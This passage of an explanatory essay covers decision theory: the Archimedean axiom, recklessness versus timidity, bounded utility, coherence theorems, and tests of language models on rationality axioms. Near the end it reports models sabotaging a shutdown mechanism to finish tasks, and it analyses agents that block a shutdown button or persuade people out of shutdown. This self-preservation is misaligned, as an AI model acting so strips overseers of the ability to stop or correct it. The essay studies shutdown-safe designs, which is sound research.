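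### Is it fanatical to break the axiom?

Gustafsson adds that if Leo values a reconciliation infinitely more than a week at home, he should be willing to pay any finite sum for any increase in his chance of reconciling, however small. Suppose an exploiter charges him $5 for a one-in-a-billion chance, another $5 to add a chance of one in two billion, another $5 to add one in four billion, and so on. His total chance never reaches two in a billion, but his bill grows without limit. Gustafsson says this seems fanatical.

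An agent can satisfy the axiom and still behave in a similar way. Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, imagine someone on her deathbed with a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives ten years with probability 0.999. She accepts this trade and every later one, each of which multiplies the years by ten and the probability by 0.999. After 50,000 trades, she has less than one chance in 10²¹ of living for 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ years, and she dies that night.

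If her utility is proportional to the number of happy years, each trade multiplies her expected utility by 9.99, so she has to accept them all. She has an ordinary utility function and satisfies all four axioms. Unlike Leo, she won't pay $5 for a chance at a given prize if the chance is small enough, but the devil can always offer a larger prize.

Beckstead and Thomas call a theory *reckless* if it recommends giving up any sure good, however great, for any chance, however tiny, of a large enough finite gain. Hayden Wilkinson defended nearly the same property in 2022 under the name *fanaticism*. The alternative is to refuse one of the devil's trades. A theory is *timid* if, however strictly we define "slight", it sometimes lets an agent refuse a slight drop in the probability of winning no matter how much the prize grows.

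A transitive theory must be either timid or reckless. If it is not timid, a large enough increase in the prize always makes up for a slight drop in probability. A finite number of such steps can take the probability from 1 to any figure above zero, and by transitivity the last ticket is better than the first, so the theory is reckless. An agent that maximises expected utility is timid if its utility has an upper limit and reckless if it does not.

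None of the four axioms requires utility to be bounded when lotteries have finitely many outcomes. Someone who defends the Archimedean axiom because violating it is fanatical should therefore also want bounded utility, which is a stronger requirement.

### The price of bounded utility

Suppose that 10¹⁰ years of happy life already come extremely close to the upper limit. Beckstead and Thomas describe two gambles on a fair coin:

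| Gamble | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| First | 10¹⁰ happy years | an hour of misery |
| Second | 10⁸⁰ happy years | an hour and one second of misery |

The agent takes the first, because the additional years add less utility than one second of misery removes. Neither probability is tiny, so we can't attribute the result to poor intuitions about small probabilities.

Another example concerns a raffle with a 10% chance of setting off a mechanism that saves 1,000 lives. Engineers could redesign the mechanism to save 10,000 lives, but with a 1% chance of failing and saving only 999. This seems a clear improvement. They could then increase the larger number to 100,000 and reduce the smaller one to 998, which seems better again. After a thousand such changes, the mechanism saves 10¹⁰⁰³ lives when it works and nobody when it fails. Together, the changes reduce the chance of saving anyone only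 from 10% to 9.9%. A timid theory may imply that the final design is no better than the first, but it must then also imply that at least one of the thousand changes was not an improvement.

If the limit applies to the value of the whole world, events we can't influence also affect what we should do. If a great many excellent lives existed in remote galaxies long ago, the world would already be close to the limit, and greatly improving the lives of hundreds of millions of people in extreme poverty would add almost no value.

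A bound on utility doesn't prevent an agent from favoring very unlikely benefits. Beckstead and Thomas imagine a Utopia whose historians are almost certain that the past was good, but can't quite rule out a conspiracy to hide a terrible one. One policy would modestly benefit everyone alive if the past was good, and another would give a similar benefit to only a few people, and only if the conspiracy theory is true. If the past was good, the world is already so near the limit that benefits to everyone add very little utility, so the agent may choose the policy that almost certainly helps nobody.

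These drawbacks are most serious for theories about the value of lives. A limit on how much Vera can care about pennies, or even about extra years of her own life, is easier to accept. But the Archimedean axiom is supposed to apply to every rational agent, including one that cares about how many people it saves.

Ignoring very small probabilities is another way to avoid recklessness. But an agent that deletes every outcome whose probability is below some threshold may have nothing left. If someone's remaining life could be any length between zero and one year, with every length equally likely, each exact length has probability zero. Beckstead and Thomas avoid this problem by giving only tie-breaking weight to results in the extreme tails of a lottery. With a threshold of 0.00001, however, the agent would still give up any sure good for a 0.000011 chance of a large enough one. When the chances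 are close to the threshold, it would also never prefer a chance of creating 10⁸⁰ lives to a very slightly higher chance of creating one.

In a blog post, *Formal Decision Theory Is an Optional Tool* (2024), the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel responds to the devil's deals by treating decision theory as a tool that we may set aside when values are so huge that it stops working. This is reasonable advice for someone who would otherwise follow the formula to her death. But the person with the ticket still has to accept or refuse each trade, and the three unattractive options concern her preferences, whether or not she uses a theory to form them.

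### Infinite prizes and infinite lotteries

An agent with unbounded utility satisfies the axiom only as long as every prize is finite. Suppose that living forever is also possible, and that it is better than living for any finite time. Beckstead and Thomas compare three options:

- living forever with probability p, and otherwise gaining nothing
- living for y years with the same probability, and otherwise gaining nothing
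- living for x years for certain

If the agent is reckless, some finite y makes the second option better than the third. The first is at least as good as the second, because it gives at least as much whatever happens. By transitivity, any chance of living forever is better than any finite number of years for certain. The agent therefore violates the Archimedean axiom in the same way as Leo.

The same thing can happen when every prize is finite, if one lottery can have infinitely many of them. In the St Petersburg game, a fair coin is tossed until it lands heads. The game pays $2 if this happens on the first toss, $4 on the second, $8 on the third, and so on. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The St. Petersburg Paradox* sets out, the expected payment is

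½ × 2 + ¼ × 4 + ⅛ × 8 + … = 1 + 1 + 1 + …,

which grows without limit.

In *Infinite Prospects*, Russell and Isaacs (2020) discuss Lin, whose utility is proportional to money. A version of the St. Petersburg game that pays nothing if it lasts more than n tosses is worth n dollars to her. The full game is better than every such version, so it is worth more to her than any finite sum. A one-in-a-million chance to play is also worth more than any finite sum, because a millionth of n dollars grows without limit as n increases. Lin therefore prefers any chance of playing, however small, to $1,000, which violates the Archimedean axiom.

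If the axiom must hold for lotteries like this one, Lin's utility has to be bounded. The philosopher James Joyce has argued for bounded utility in roughly this way. Russell and Isaacs reject his assumption that rationality requires the axiom. They think that theorists adopt the axiom because it simplifies the mathematics, and that this gives Lin no reason to change her preferences.

They do think that Lin has a problem, because a real money pump works on her. She holds a ticket for one St Petersburg game, and a stranger holds a ticket for another. The stranger will visit her unless she pays $50 to cancel the meeting. At the meeting, she would learn what her ticket has won and could then pay $100 to swap it for the stranger's unplayed ticket. She knows that she would swap, because her winnings will be finite and she values an unplayed ticket above every finite sum. But for now, both tickets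 are unplayed and offer the same odds, so she would rather keep hers and lose $50 than get the stranger's and lose $100. She therefore pays to cancel, although she could have kept her ticket for free by attending the meeting and refusing to swap.

Russell and Isaacs trace this to a violation of what they call Countable Independence, which extends independence to mixtures of infinitely many lotteries. Lin considers the game better than every prize it can pay. But the game is both a mixture of its prizes and a mixture of infinitely many copies of itself, so the principle implies that the game is worse than itself.

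Some agents violate the Archimedean axiom without having this problem. Russell and Isaacs describe Maggie, who can go to the aquarium, go to the park or stay at home. She always prefers the lottery with the higher chance of the aquarium, and compares the chances of the park only if the chances of the aquarium are equal. Because there are only three possible outcomes, no lottery can be better for her than every outcome it might give. More generally, Countable Independence rules out any infinite sequence of options in which each is at least twice as good as the one before, relative to some baseline. Maggie's preferences contain no such sequence, but Lin's do.

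Leo and Vera also escape this pump if we consider only the three outcomes in each of their examples. If Vera valued pennies without limit, she could have Lin's problem, but it would come from how she values pennies, not from her attitude to death. So once we allow infinite lotteries, the kind of argument that defenders of the axioms rely on counts against some agents with ordinary unbounded utilities and fails against some agents with infinite preferences.

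Anyone who keeps unbounded utility must also rethink what a lottery is. Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane show in *When coherent preferences may not preserve indifference between equivalent random variables* that when gambles like the St Petersburg game have infinite value, a coherent agent cannot always be indifferent between two gambles with the same prizes and probabilities. But von Neumann and Morgenstern's framework treats any two gambles that match in this way as the same lottery. The forum post *Utility need not be bounded* proposes instead to revise Savage's axioms to allow unbounded utility.

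### Do lower values ever count?

Maggie's options in a raffle may often give her exactly the same chance of winning the aquarium, but almost everything Vera does slightly changes her chance of survival. One route to work has a slightly more dangerous crossing, and one breakfast is slightly easier to choke on. If survival always comes first, the pennies almost never affect her choice, so we might as well leave them out of her utility function.

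Vera could reply that exact ties are common from her point of view. If two coins lie side by side on a table, she has no evidence that one is more dangerous to pick up. But learning anything relevant, such as that one is closer to the edge, breaks the tie, so her lower values affect fewer of her choices as she learns more.

She might instead ignore any difference in risk smaller than one in a million. Consider these options:

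| Option | Added risk of death | Pennies |
|---|---|---|
| A | none | 1 |
| B | 0.6 in a million | 2 |
| C | 1.2 in a million | 3 |

She prefers B to A and C to B, because in each case the difference in risk is too small to count and she gets another penny. But she prefers A to C, because the difference in risk between them is large enough to count. Her preferences form a cycle, as Nora's did when she chose the healthier of two coffees that tasted the same. With larger sums of money, the Upfront Money Pump works on her.

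Vera can avoid the cycle by rounding every risk to the nearest millionth before she compares options, but she then violates independence. Suppose L gives three pennies with a risk of 0.4 in a million, and M gives one penny with no risk. Both risks round to zero, so she prefers L. A half-and-half mixture of L with a lottery that has a risk of 0.8 in a million has a risk of 0.6 in a million, which rounds up to one in a million. The same mixture with M in place of L has a risk of 0.4 in a million, which rounds down to zero. She therefore prefers the mixture with M, and the exploiter who charged Frieda for her Allais preferences could charge Vera too.

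Perhaps Vera doesn't have such precise probabilities. She may only think that each crossing has a risk between one and three in a billion, so neither is clearly safer. If she then decides by the pennies, her preferences can form a cycle again, because A may be clearly safer than C even when A and B don't clearly differ in risk and neither do B and C. If she doesn't, she has preferential gaps and gives up completeness.

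So unless Vera violates another axiom, her lower values can affect her choices only when her options tie exactly on the higher ones. But it isn't irrational to have a value that never affects one's choices. If Vera really does care infinitely more about survival than about pennies, she has no reason to regret that pennies never make a difference to what she chooses. She may even work hard for money, because money buys safety. The argument is better evidence that few people have such preferences than that nobody should have them.

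### Is the axiom only technical?

Li calls continuity "perhaps the most technical axiom", and the forum post *Money pumping* also calls it a technical assumption. One reason for this view is that no finite set of choices can show that an agent violates it. Suppose Vera has refused a thousand gambles that each offered her three pennies instead of one at some risk of death, the smallest being one in a trillion. An ordinary utility function explains all her refusals if it makes death worse than losing two trillion pennies, or $20 billion. If she later refuses a gamble with a smaller risk, we can explain that too by making death equivalent to a larger loss.

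The same method works for any finite record of lexicographic choices between lotteries with finitely many outcomes. We multiply the first value by a large enough number and add the second. An economist who wants to describe what people have chosen can therefore assume the axiom, because their recorded choices won't contradict it. Two choices can, however, show that Vera satisfies the axiom for a particular trio of options, if she accepts one gamble on death for the additional pennies and refuses another.

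If anything, this makes it harder to show that a rational agent must satisfy the Archimedean axiom. Whatever Vera chooses in a finite life, some agent that maximises expected utility would have made the same choices, so we can't point to a loss that only someone who violates the axiom would suffer.

The axiom isn't always harmless, either. Together with independence and closed preferences, it rules out gaps like Nora's. It also matters when someone has to choose utilities in advance. We found a utility for death that fitted Vera's refusals because we already knew what she had refused. A designer who wants an artificial assistant to put shutdown instructions first, as Benavoli and colleagues propose, doesn't know what tasks the assistant will face, and so can't be sure that any finite weight on obedience is large enough.

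## Is there a theorem that avoiding dominated choices means maximising expected utility?

Writers on artificial intelligence (AI) safety have often presented the money-pump argument as something stronger, a theorem that any capable agent which doesn't maximise expected utility will make dominated choices. They argued that a sufficiently advanced AI would not needlessly give up what it wants, so we could predict that it will maximise expected utility. Many went on to infer that such a system would probably gather resources and resist being switched off.

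In a 2007 paper on self-improving AI, Steve Omohundro said he had derived the expected-utility theorem from an agent's lack of vulnerabilities instead of from axioms. Eliezer Yudkowsky popularised the idea in the essay "Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities". His examples of self-defeating behaviour include paying a cent to have a switch thrown and then another cent to have it thrown back. He acknowledged that such examples are not the real theorems, and referred readers to results such as Wald's complete class theorem.

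In 2023 Thornley reviewed the theorems people had cited and argued that none of them proves that avoiding dominated choices means maximising expected utility. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem doesn't mention dominated choices. Omohundro leaves completeness out of his derivation and so mistakes the absence of cycles for transitivity. (Nora's preferences over the three hotels contain no cycle, but no utility function represents them.) Money-pump arguments connect the axioms with losses, but they rely on premises that a reader can reject, such as decision-tree separability, so Thornley doesn't count them as theorems.

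### Savage's theorem and Dutch books

Savage's theorem is about agents who have to supply their own probabilities. They choose between acts, each of which assigns an outcome to every possible state of the world. Carrying an umbrella, for example, leads to a dry walk if it rains and a useless burden if it doesn't. Savage assumed that the agent ranks all acts completely and transitively, obeys the sure-thing principle and meets several further conditions, one of which plays a similar role to the Archimedean axiom. He proved that there are probabilities and a utility function for which such an agent always prefers the act with the higher expected utility. The theorem doesn't show whether an agent that violates one of the conditions will lose anything.

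*Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026) states the version of the Dutch-book theorem that Bruno de Finetti published in 1937. An agent gives a probability for each of finitely many events and accepts bets on either side at those prices. Its stated probabilities agree with some probability function if and only if no set of these bets guarantees it a loss.

*Dutch Books for Language Models* (Andrews and Sarkar, 2026) gives an example from a language model's forecasts of a share's next-day return. The model gave a probability of 0.4000 to a fall of at most one standard deviation, 0.3833 to a rise of less than one, and 0.8167 to the return landing in either range. The first two probabilities add up to only 0.7833, so a trader can buy a bet on each of those events and sell a bet on the third. The payouts cancel whatever the share does, and the trader keeps the difference of about 0.033.

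This is a real theorem about avoiding sure losses, but it concerns beliefs. Maurice could have flawless probabilities and still have circular preferences about holidays. The theorem also assumes that the agent will take either side of a bet at a single price. Someone who would pay at most 0.3 for a bet and sell it for no less than 0.5 can avoid sure losses without settling on one probability. The trader can't exploit the gap, because she doesn't trade at the prices in between.

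### Wald's complete class theorem

The statistician Abraham Wald's theorem comes closest to the claim, since it starts from the absence of dominated choices and ends with expected utility.

Suppose a farmer must choose a crop before knowing whether the summer will be wet or dry. Rice is worth 10 in a wet summer and nothing in a dry one, or (10, 0) for short. Millet is worth (0, 10) and potatoes (4, 4). The farmer could also toss a coin between rice and millet. Whatever the weather, the toss gives an even chance of 10 or 0, so its expected value is (5, 5). This beats potatoes in both kinds of summer, so potatoes are a dominated choice.

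No beliefs about the weather would make potatoes the best choice either. If the probability of a wet summer is p, rice has an expected value of 10p and millet 10(1 − p). One of these is always at least 5, and potatoes are worth only 4. If potatoes were worth 6 in either kind of summer, no mixture of rice and millet would beat them in both, and they would be the best choice for any p between 0.4 and 0.6.

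Wald proved that, with finitely many states and finitely many options, which the agent may mix by randomising, an option is undominated if and only if it maximises expected utility under some probabilities that are all above zero. We can see why by plotting each option's value in a wet summer against its value in a dry one. The options and their mixtures fill a polygon, and the undominated ones lie along its upper right edge. Through each of these points, we can draw a straight line that has no part of the polygon beyond it. The slope of the line gives the probabilities.

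The options can also be whole policies, which specify what to do after each observation, so the theorem links choices made at different times. Suppose the farmer first chooses between (1, 0) and (0, 2), and later, still without knowing the weather, between (2, 0) and (0, 1). Taking (1, 0) makes sense if a wet summer is at least twice as likely as a dry one. Taking (0, 1) makes sense if a dry summer is at least twice as likely as a wet one. If the farmer does both and the values are added together, the total is (1, 1), while the opposite choices would have given (2, 2). To avoid this, the farmer needs a single set of probabilities that fits both choices.

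But the argument against potatoes relied on valuing an even chance of 10 or 0 at 5. If the numbers are sacks of grain, a cautious farmer may prefer four sacks for certain to the coin toss, and that choice is not dominated. The toss is worth 5 only if the numbers are von Neumann-Morgenstern utilities, which means the farmer already maximises expected utility whenever the probabilities are known. One of Buchak's agents, with r(p) = p², values the toss at 2.5 and so keeps the potatoes.

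The theorem therefore assumes all four axioms for lotteries with known probabilities, and shows that the agent must also act as if it had probabilities for the weather. This is a good argument for having coherent beliefs. But it can't show that Nora must rank the coast against the mountains, because the theorem assumes that each of her outcomes already has a single number.

The forum post *Let's look for coherence theorems* asks whether avoiding dominated choices still means maximising expected utility under weaker assumptions. The agent may be unable to rank some outcomes against each other, and a game may go on forever. In the post's counterexample, a whole number is hidden, and the agent can either refuse to play or name a number. It loses if the numbers match and wins otherwise. Refusing is not dominated, because any number the agent names could be the hidden one.

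Yet refusing never maximises expected utility. No matter how the agent spreads its probabilities over infinitely many numbers, some number is so unlikely to match that naming it is worth the risk. Vera would refuse if losing meant death. The post leaves open whether the claim holds for games with a fixed maximum length. One commenter objected that an agent which turns down every good bet because it might lose is surely doing something wrong. That may be so, but its mistake would not be a dominated choice.

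### What is left of the claim?

The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah replied to Thornley that plain-English summaries always leave out some of a theorem's assumptions. He thought people who spoke of coherence theorems were assuming completeness, and that with complete and transitive preferences, Wald's theorem gives the result they wanted. Thornley agreed about the mathematics. The example of the farmer's potatoes suggests that independence must also be assumed, because Buchak's agents rank all their options and still prefer the potatoes.

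Shah also offered a small theorem of his own. Suppose an agent has a price it would pay to move from any possible world to any other, negative if it would have to be paid to move, and suppose no circle of moves ever costs it money overall. If it would pay to move from a first world to a second, and from the second to a third, then it must demand money to move from the third back to the first. Otherwise the three moves would form a circle with a positive total cost. As Shah noted, the theorem implicitly assumes completeness, because the agent has a price for every pair. Thornley accepted the result but pointed out that it excludes only cycles.

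Leaving out an assumption does little harm if every agent satisfies it, but not every agent satisfies completeness. An agent with incomplete preferences can still avoid dominated choices by never taking an option worse than one it has turned down.

Someone who only wants to predict what an AI will do may not care whether its preferences have gaps, provided that it behaves like an expected-utility maximiser. Wald's geometry partly supports this view, because in a single decision problem an observer can treat Nora as maximising a weighted average of her two utility functions. But the weights may change from one problem to the next. If she acted as if swimming mattered more in June and quiet mattered more in July, the utility function we inferred in June would give the wrong prediction for July.

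In 2018 Shah had already raised a more basic difficulty with predicting behaviour from expected utility. Any behaviour maximises some utility function if we describe the outcomes finely enough. A robot that only twitches maximises expected utility if we assign a utility of 1 to every history of the world in which it twitches exactly as it does, and 0 to every other history. Mr. S. also maximises expected utility if we give the highest utility to the history in which he pays the department head $25 for the job he already had.

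So we can't predict anything from the claim that an AI will maximise expected utility until we restrict what its utility function can depend on. Gustafsson's limit on redescription may be a fair way to judge Mr. S., but a machine might care about its own twitches whether or not that is rational. Shah concluded that anyone who argues that advanced AI is dangerous must show separately that it will pursue goals in the ordinary sense. He thinks there are plausible arguments for this, but that they don't come from coherence.

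An advanced AI would also be unlikely to put avoiding exploitation above everything else. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) cites a 2023 argument by the philosopher Adam Bales that behaving as an expected-utility maximiser can have considerable drawbacks and only limited benefits. An AI that seldom meets an exploiter loses little by keeping a few inconsistent preferences, whereas working out a consistent ranking of everything takes a great deal of computation.

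Even without an exploiter, an agent can waste resources by spending them to go from one state of affairs to another and back again. Training that rewards good results should remove some of that waste, but mainly in the situations that come up in training. That falls far short of giving the agent a single utility function over all possible outcomes.

### Leaving shutdown times unranked

If capable agents don't have to satisfy every axiom, a designer could drop one on purpose, and two proposals do this to make an AI accept being shut down. Benavoli and colleagues cite an experiment by Schlatter and colleagues in which language models learned that they would be shut down while they still had tasks to finish. Some models, including Grok 4, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, sometimes sabotaged the shutdown mechanism to complete a task. Most models resisted more often when the instruction to allow shutdown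 was in the system prompt, which is supposed to take precedence over what the user writes.

Thornley has proved theorems that suggest why such behaviour is hard to avoid. An agent that prefers its shutdown button to stay unpressed will try to prevent people from pressing it, and one that prefers the opposite will try to get it pressed. An agent that discriminates finely enough between outcomes to be useful will often have one of these preferences.

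He proposes giving the agent preferences only between courses of events with the same shutdown time. Suppose its task is to collect coins. It prefers three coins to two if shutdown comes early in both cases, and eight to seven if shutdown comes late in both cases. But it has a preferential gap between early and late shutdown, however many coins each would bring.

Indifference wouldn't work here. If the agent were indifferent between eight coins with late shutdown and three coins with early shutdown, and also between those eight coins and two coins with early shutdown, transitivity would make it indifferent between three coins and two, so it would have no reason to do its job well.

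The agent usually won't know when shutdown will come, so Thornley adds a rule. The agent compares its options separately for each possible shutdown time, and rejects one if another does at least as well for every time and better for some. Suppose the agent can spend one coin to block the button, which makes early shutdown less likely.

| Option | Chance of early shutdown | Coins if early | Coins if late |
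|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the button alone | 50% | 3 | 8 |
| Block the button | 10% | 2 | 7 |

An agent that maximised the expected number of coins would block the button, because blocking yields 0.1 × 2 + 0.9 × 7 = 6.5 coins on average and leaving it alone yields 5.5. Thornley's agent leaves the button alone, because blocking costs it a coin whether shutdown comes early or late. The rule doesn't guarantee this if blocking is free. If some way of working earned more coins whether shutdown came early or late, and also delayed shutdown, the agent would choose it.

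Read as a preference, this rule violates part of independence as well as completeness. Suppose a third option gives a 10% chance of early shutdown with three coins, a 50% chance of late shutdown with eight coins, and a 40% chance of late shutdown with seven coins. The agent prefers to leave the button alone, because that is equally good if shutdown is early and better on average if it is late. The two options share a 10% chance of "early, three coins" and a 50% chance of "late, eight coins". The remaining 40% is "early, three coins" if the agent leaves the button alone and "late, seven coins" under the third option, and the agent has no preference between those outcomes. It therefore ranks the full options but not the parts where they differ, which the two-way form of independence forbids, so no set of utility functions can represent this agent.

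### Putting the shutdown instruction first

In December 2025, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon proposed giving up the Archimedean axiom instead. They want an assistant that never blocks a shutdown a person asks for, never causes one when the person wants it to stay on, and ranks its tasks the same way in both situations.

Adding a fixed bonus for obeying to the value of the task is not always enough, because what the assistant could gain by disobeying grows with the number of its tasks. An infinite bonus would give the assistant no reason to do good work, because infinity plus the value of a well-done task is no greater than infinity plus the value of a badly done one. An infinitely negative utility for death fails for the same reason.

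Benavoli and colleagues therefore use a lexicographic utility, which ranks options by a first number and uses a second only to break ties. The first number is 1 if the assistant obeys and 0 if it doesn't, and the second is the value of the tasks. The assistant then obeys however many tasks are at stake, and does the tasks as well as it can while obeying.

They doubt that an assistant could reliably learn this ranking from people's choices. If the training data didn't record which instruction the person had given, the assistant would learn a fixed preference for staying on or for shutting down, whichever was more common, and that kind of preference causes problems in Thornley's theorems. They suggest building in the priority on obedience and letting the assistant learn only the values of its tasks.

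They also admit that such rankings become awkward when the assistant can't be sure what its actions will lead to. An assistant that put "do not kill" first might refuse to drive to get coffee, since every drive carries some risk of killing someone. They consider shutdown an easier case because the instruction is clear, provided that something can handle the consequences, such as a pilot who can take over when the autopilot turns off.

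Another problem is that the model takes the person's instruction as given. An assistant that obeys gets a 1 whether the person has asked it to shut down or to stay on. If we use the same numbers to compare these two situations, they score equally, so the tasks decide which one the assistant prefers. An assistant that could talk the person out of a shutdown would then have a reason to do so. Thornley's agent would not try if trying cost it even one coin whenever shutdown came.

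### Testing language models on the axioms

*Sparks of Rationality* (Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues, 2026) tested language models on all four axioms. The models had to answer "A", "B" or "Indifferent" to questions about money and morals.

| Axiom | What the researchers asked | What counted against the model |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | the same question twice, with the options in a different order | calling the options incomparable, or changing its choice with the order |
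| Transitivity | all three comparisons between three options | preferences that don't fit a ranking |
| Archimedean | $20 for certain, or $30 with probability p and otherwise $10, for p from 0 to 100% in steps of 5 | switching between the options more than once |
| Independence | two options, and then both mixed with the same third option | a reversed preference |

Models that wrote out their reasoning before answering complied with the axioms more often than models that didn't, across several families and sizes. Steering models towards emotions such as fear or anger modestly reduced compliance.

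It is less clear what we can learn about the axioms from these scores. In the Archimedean test, the researchers told the models to maximise their money, so simple arithmetic gives the correct answers. A model that switched back and forth would violate independence or transitivity, because a higher chance of the better prize should never make a gamble worse. A model that refused the gamble at every probability below 100% would switch only once and pass, even though Vera violates the axiom in exactly this way. Andrews notes that continuity conditions have no content for a finite collection of options, so no better list of questions would solve the problem.

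The completeness test has a different weakness. A model may give the same answer in both orders because it has a preference, or because it settles an unranked pair in the same arbitrary way each time. Tak and colleagues report a case where Qwen-3-8B had to choose between $20 and $30. In its written reasoning, it decided to answer "Indifferent" because an AI can't receive money, but its final answer was the $30.

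Other researchers have measured completeness in ways even further from the axiom. *Utility Engineering* (2025) uses decisiveness, or how consistently a model picks one option over another. But an agent indifferent between all options would satisfy completeness without being decisive. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) uses the probability that the model's answer is one of the options on the menu, which tests whether the model follows the format of the question.

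Transitivity is easier to test. *Utility Engineering* gave 23 models forced choices between pairs drawn from 500 outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot. Preference cycles became rarer as models grew more capable, and made up less than 1% of the sampled triples for the largest models. The gap between the utility a model seemed to assign to a lottery and the expected utility of the lottery's prizes also shrank with scale.

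*Benchmarking the rationality of AI decision making using the transitivity axiom* (2025) tested ten Llama models against two standards from the debate over Tversky's experiment. One requires that majority choices be transitive, and the other that choices come from a changing mixture of transitive rankings. Only models further trained for chat or for following instructions showed substantial violations, and only Llama 3 8B Instruct violated both.

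Moral choices were less orderly. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) tested five models on 12 sets of short stories in which moral principles conflicted, giving 60 sets of choices. In 36 of these, the model's majority choices fitted a single ranking of the principles, but in only 8 did the model also follow that ranking at least nine times out of ten. GPT-5.2 did best, with 10 of its 12 sets fitting a ranking and 6 meeting the stricter standard.

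For beliefs, Andrews and Sarkar measured incoherence by the size of the best Dutch book, the most profit a trader could guarantee for each dollar staked. They collected 365,100 probability forecasts about share returns from 15 models. On simple questions about one share on one day, the guaranteed profit ranged from about 0.2 cents against GPT-OSS-120B to 20 cents against Mistral Small 3.2. The models' accuracy differed far less, though the more coherent models also tended to be more accurate. Irrelevant details in the question could increase the guaranteed profit tenfold.

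Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) challenge the finding that larger models have more coherent preferences in *Incoherent Values?*. They took 100 outcomes from *Utility Engineering* and wrote seven versions of each, from least to most attractive. They compared every version with 30 other outcomes, 20 times each. A coherent model should never choose a more attractive version less often than a less attractive one. The table shows how often three sizes of GPT-5.4 passed this test across all seven versions.

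| Model | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano (smallest) | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 (largest) | 41.3% | 58.6% |

Reasoning helped every model, as it did in *Sparks of Rationality*, but the largest model did worse than the middle one. The test is strict, since one small dip anywhere in the seven versions counts as a failure.

Ajayi and colleagues interpret a failure as intransitivity, meaning that the model prefers A to B and an improved A to A, but B to the improved A. As in the small-improvement argument about Ines, incomplete preferences are another possible explanation. If Ines had to choose between law and music 20 times, she might pick law 12 times, and then pick the better-paid version of law over music only 9 times in the next 20. Her preferences would be incomplete but not necessarily intransitive. Some of the model's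 failures may have the same cause, but forced choices can't reveal how many, because a model with incomplete preferences still has to answer A or B.
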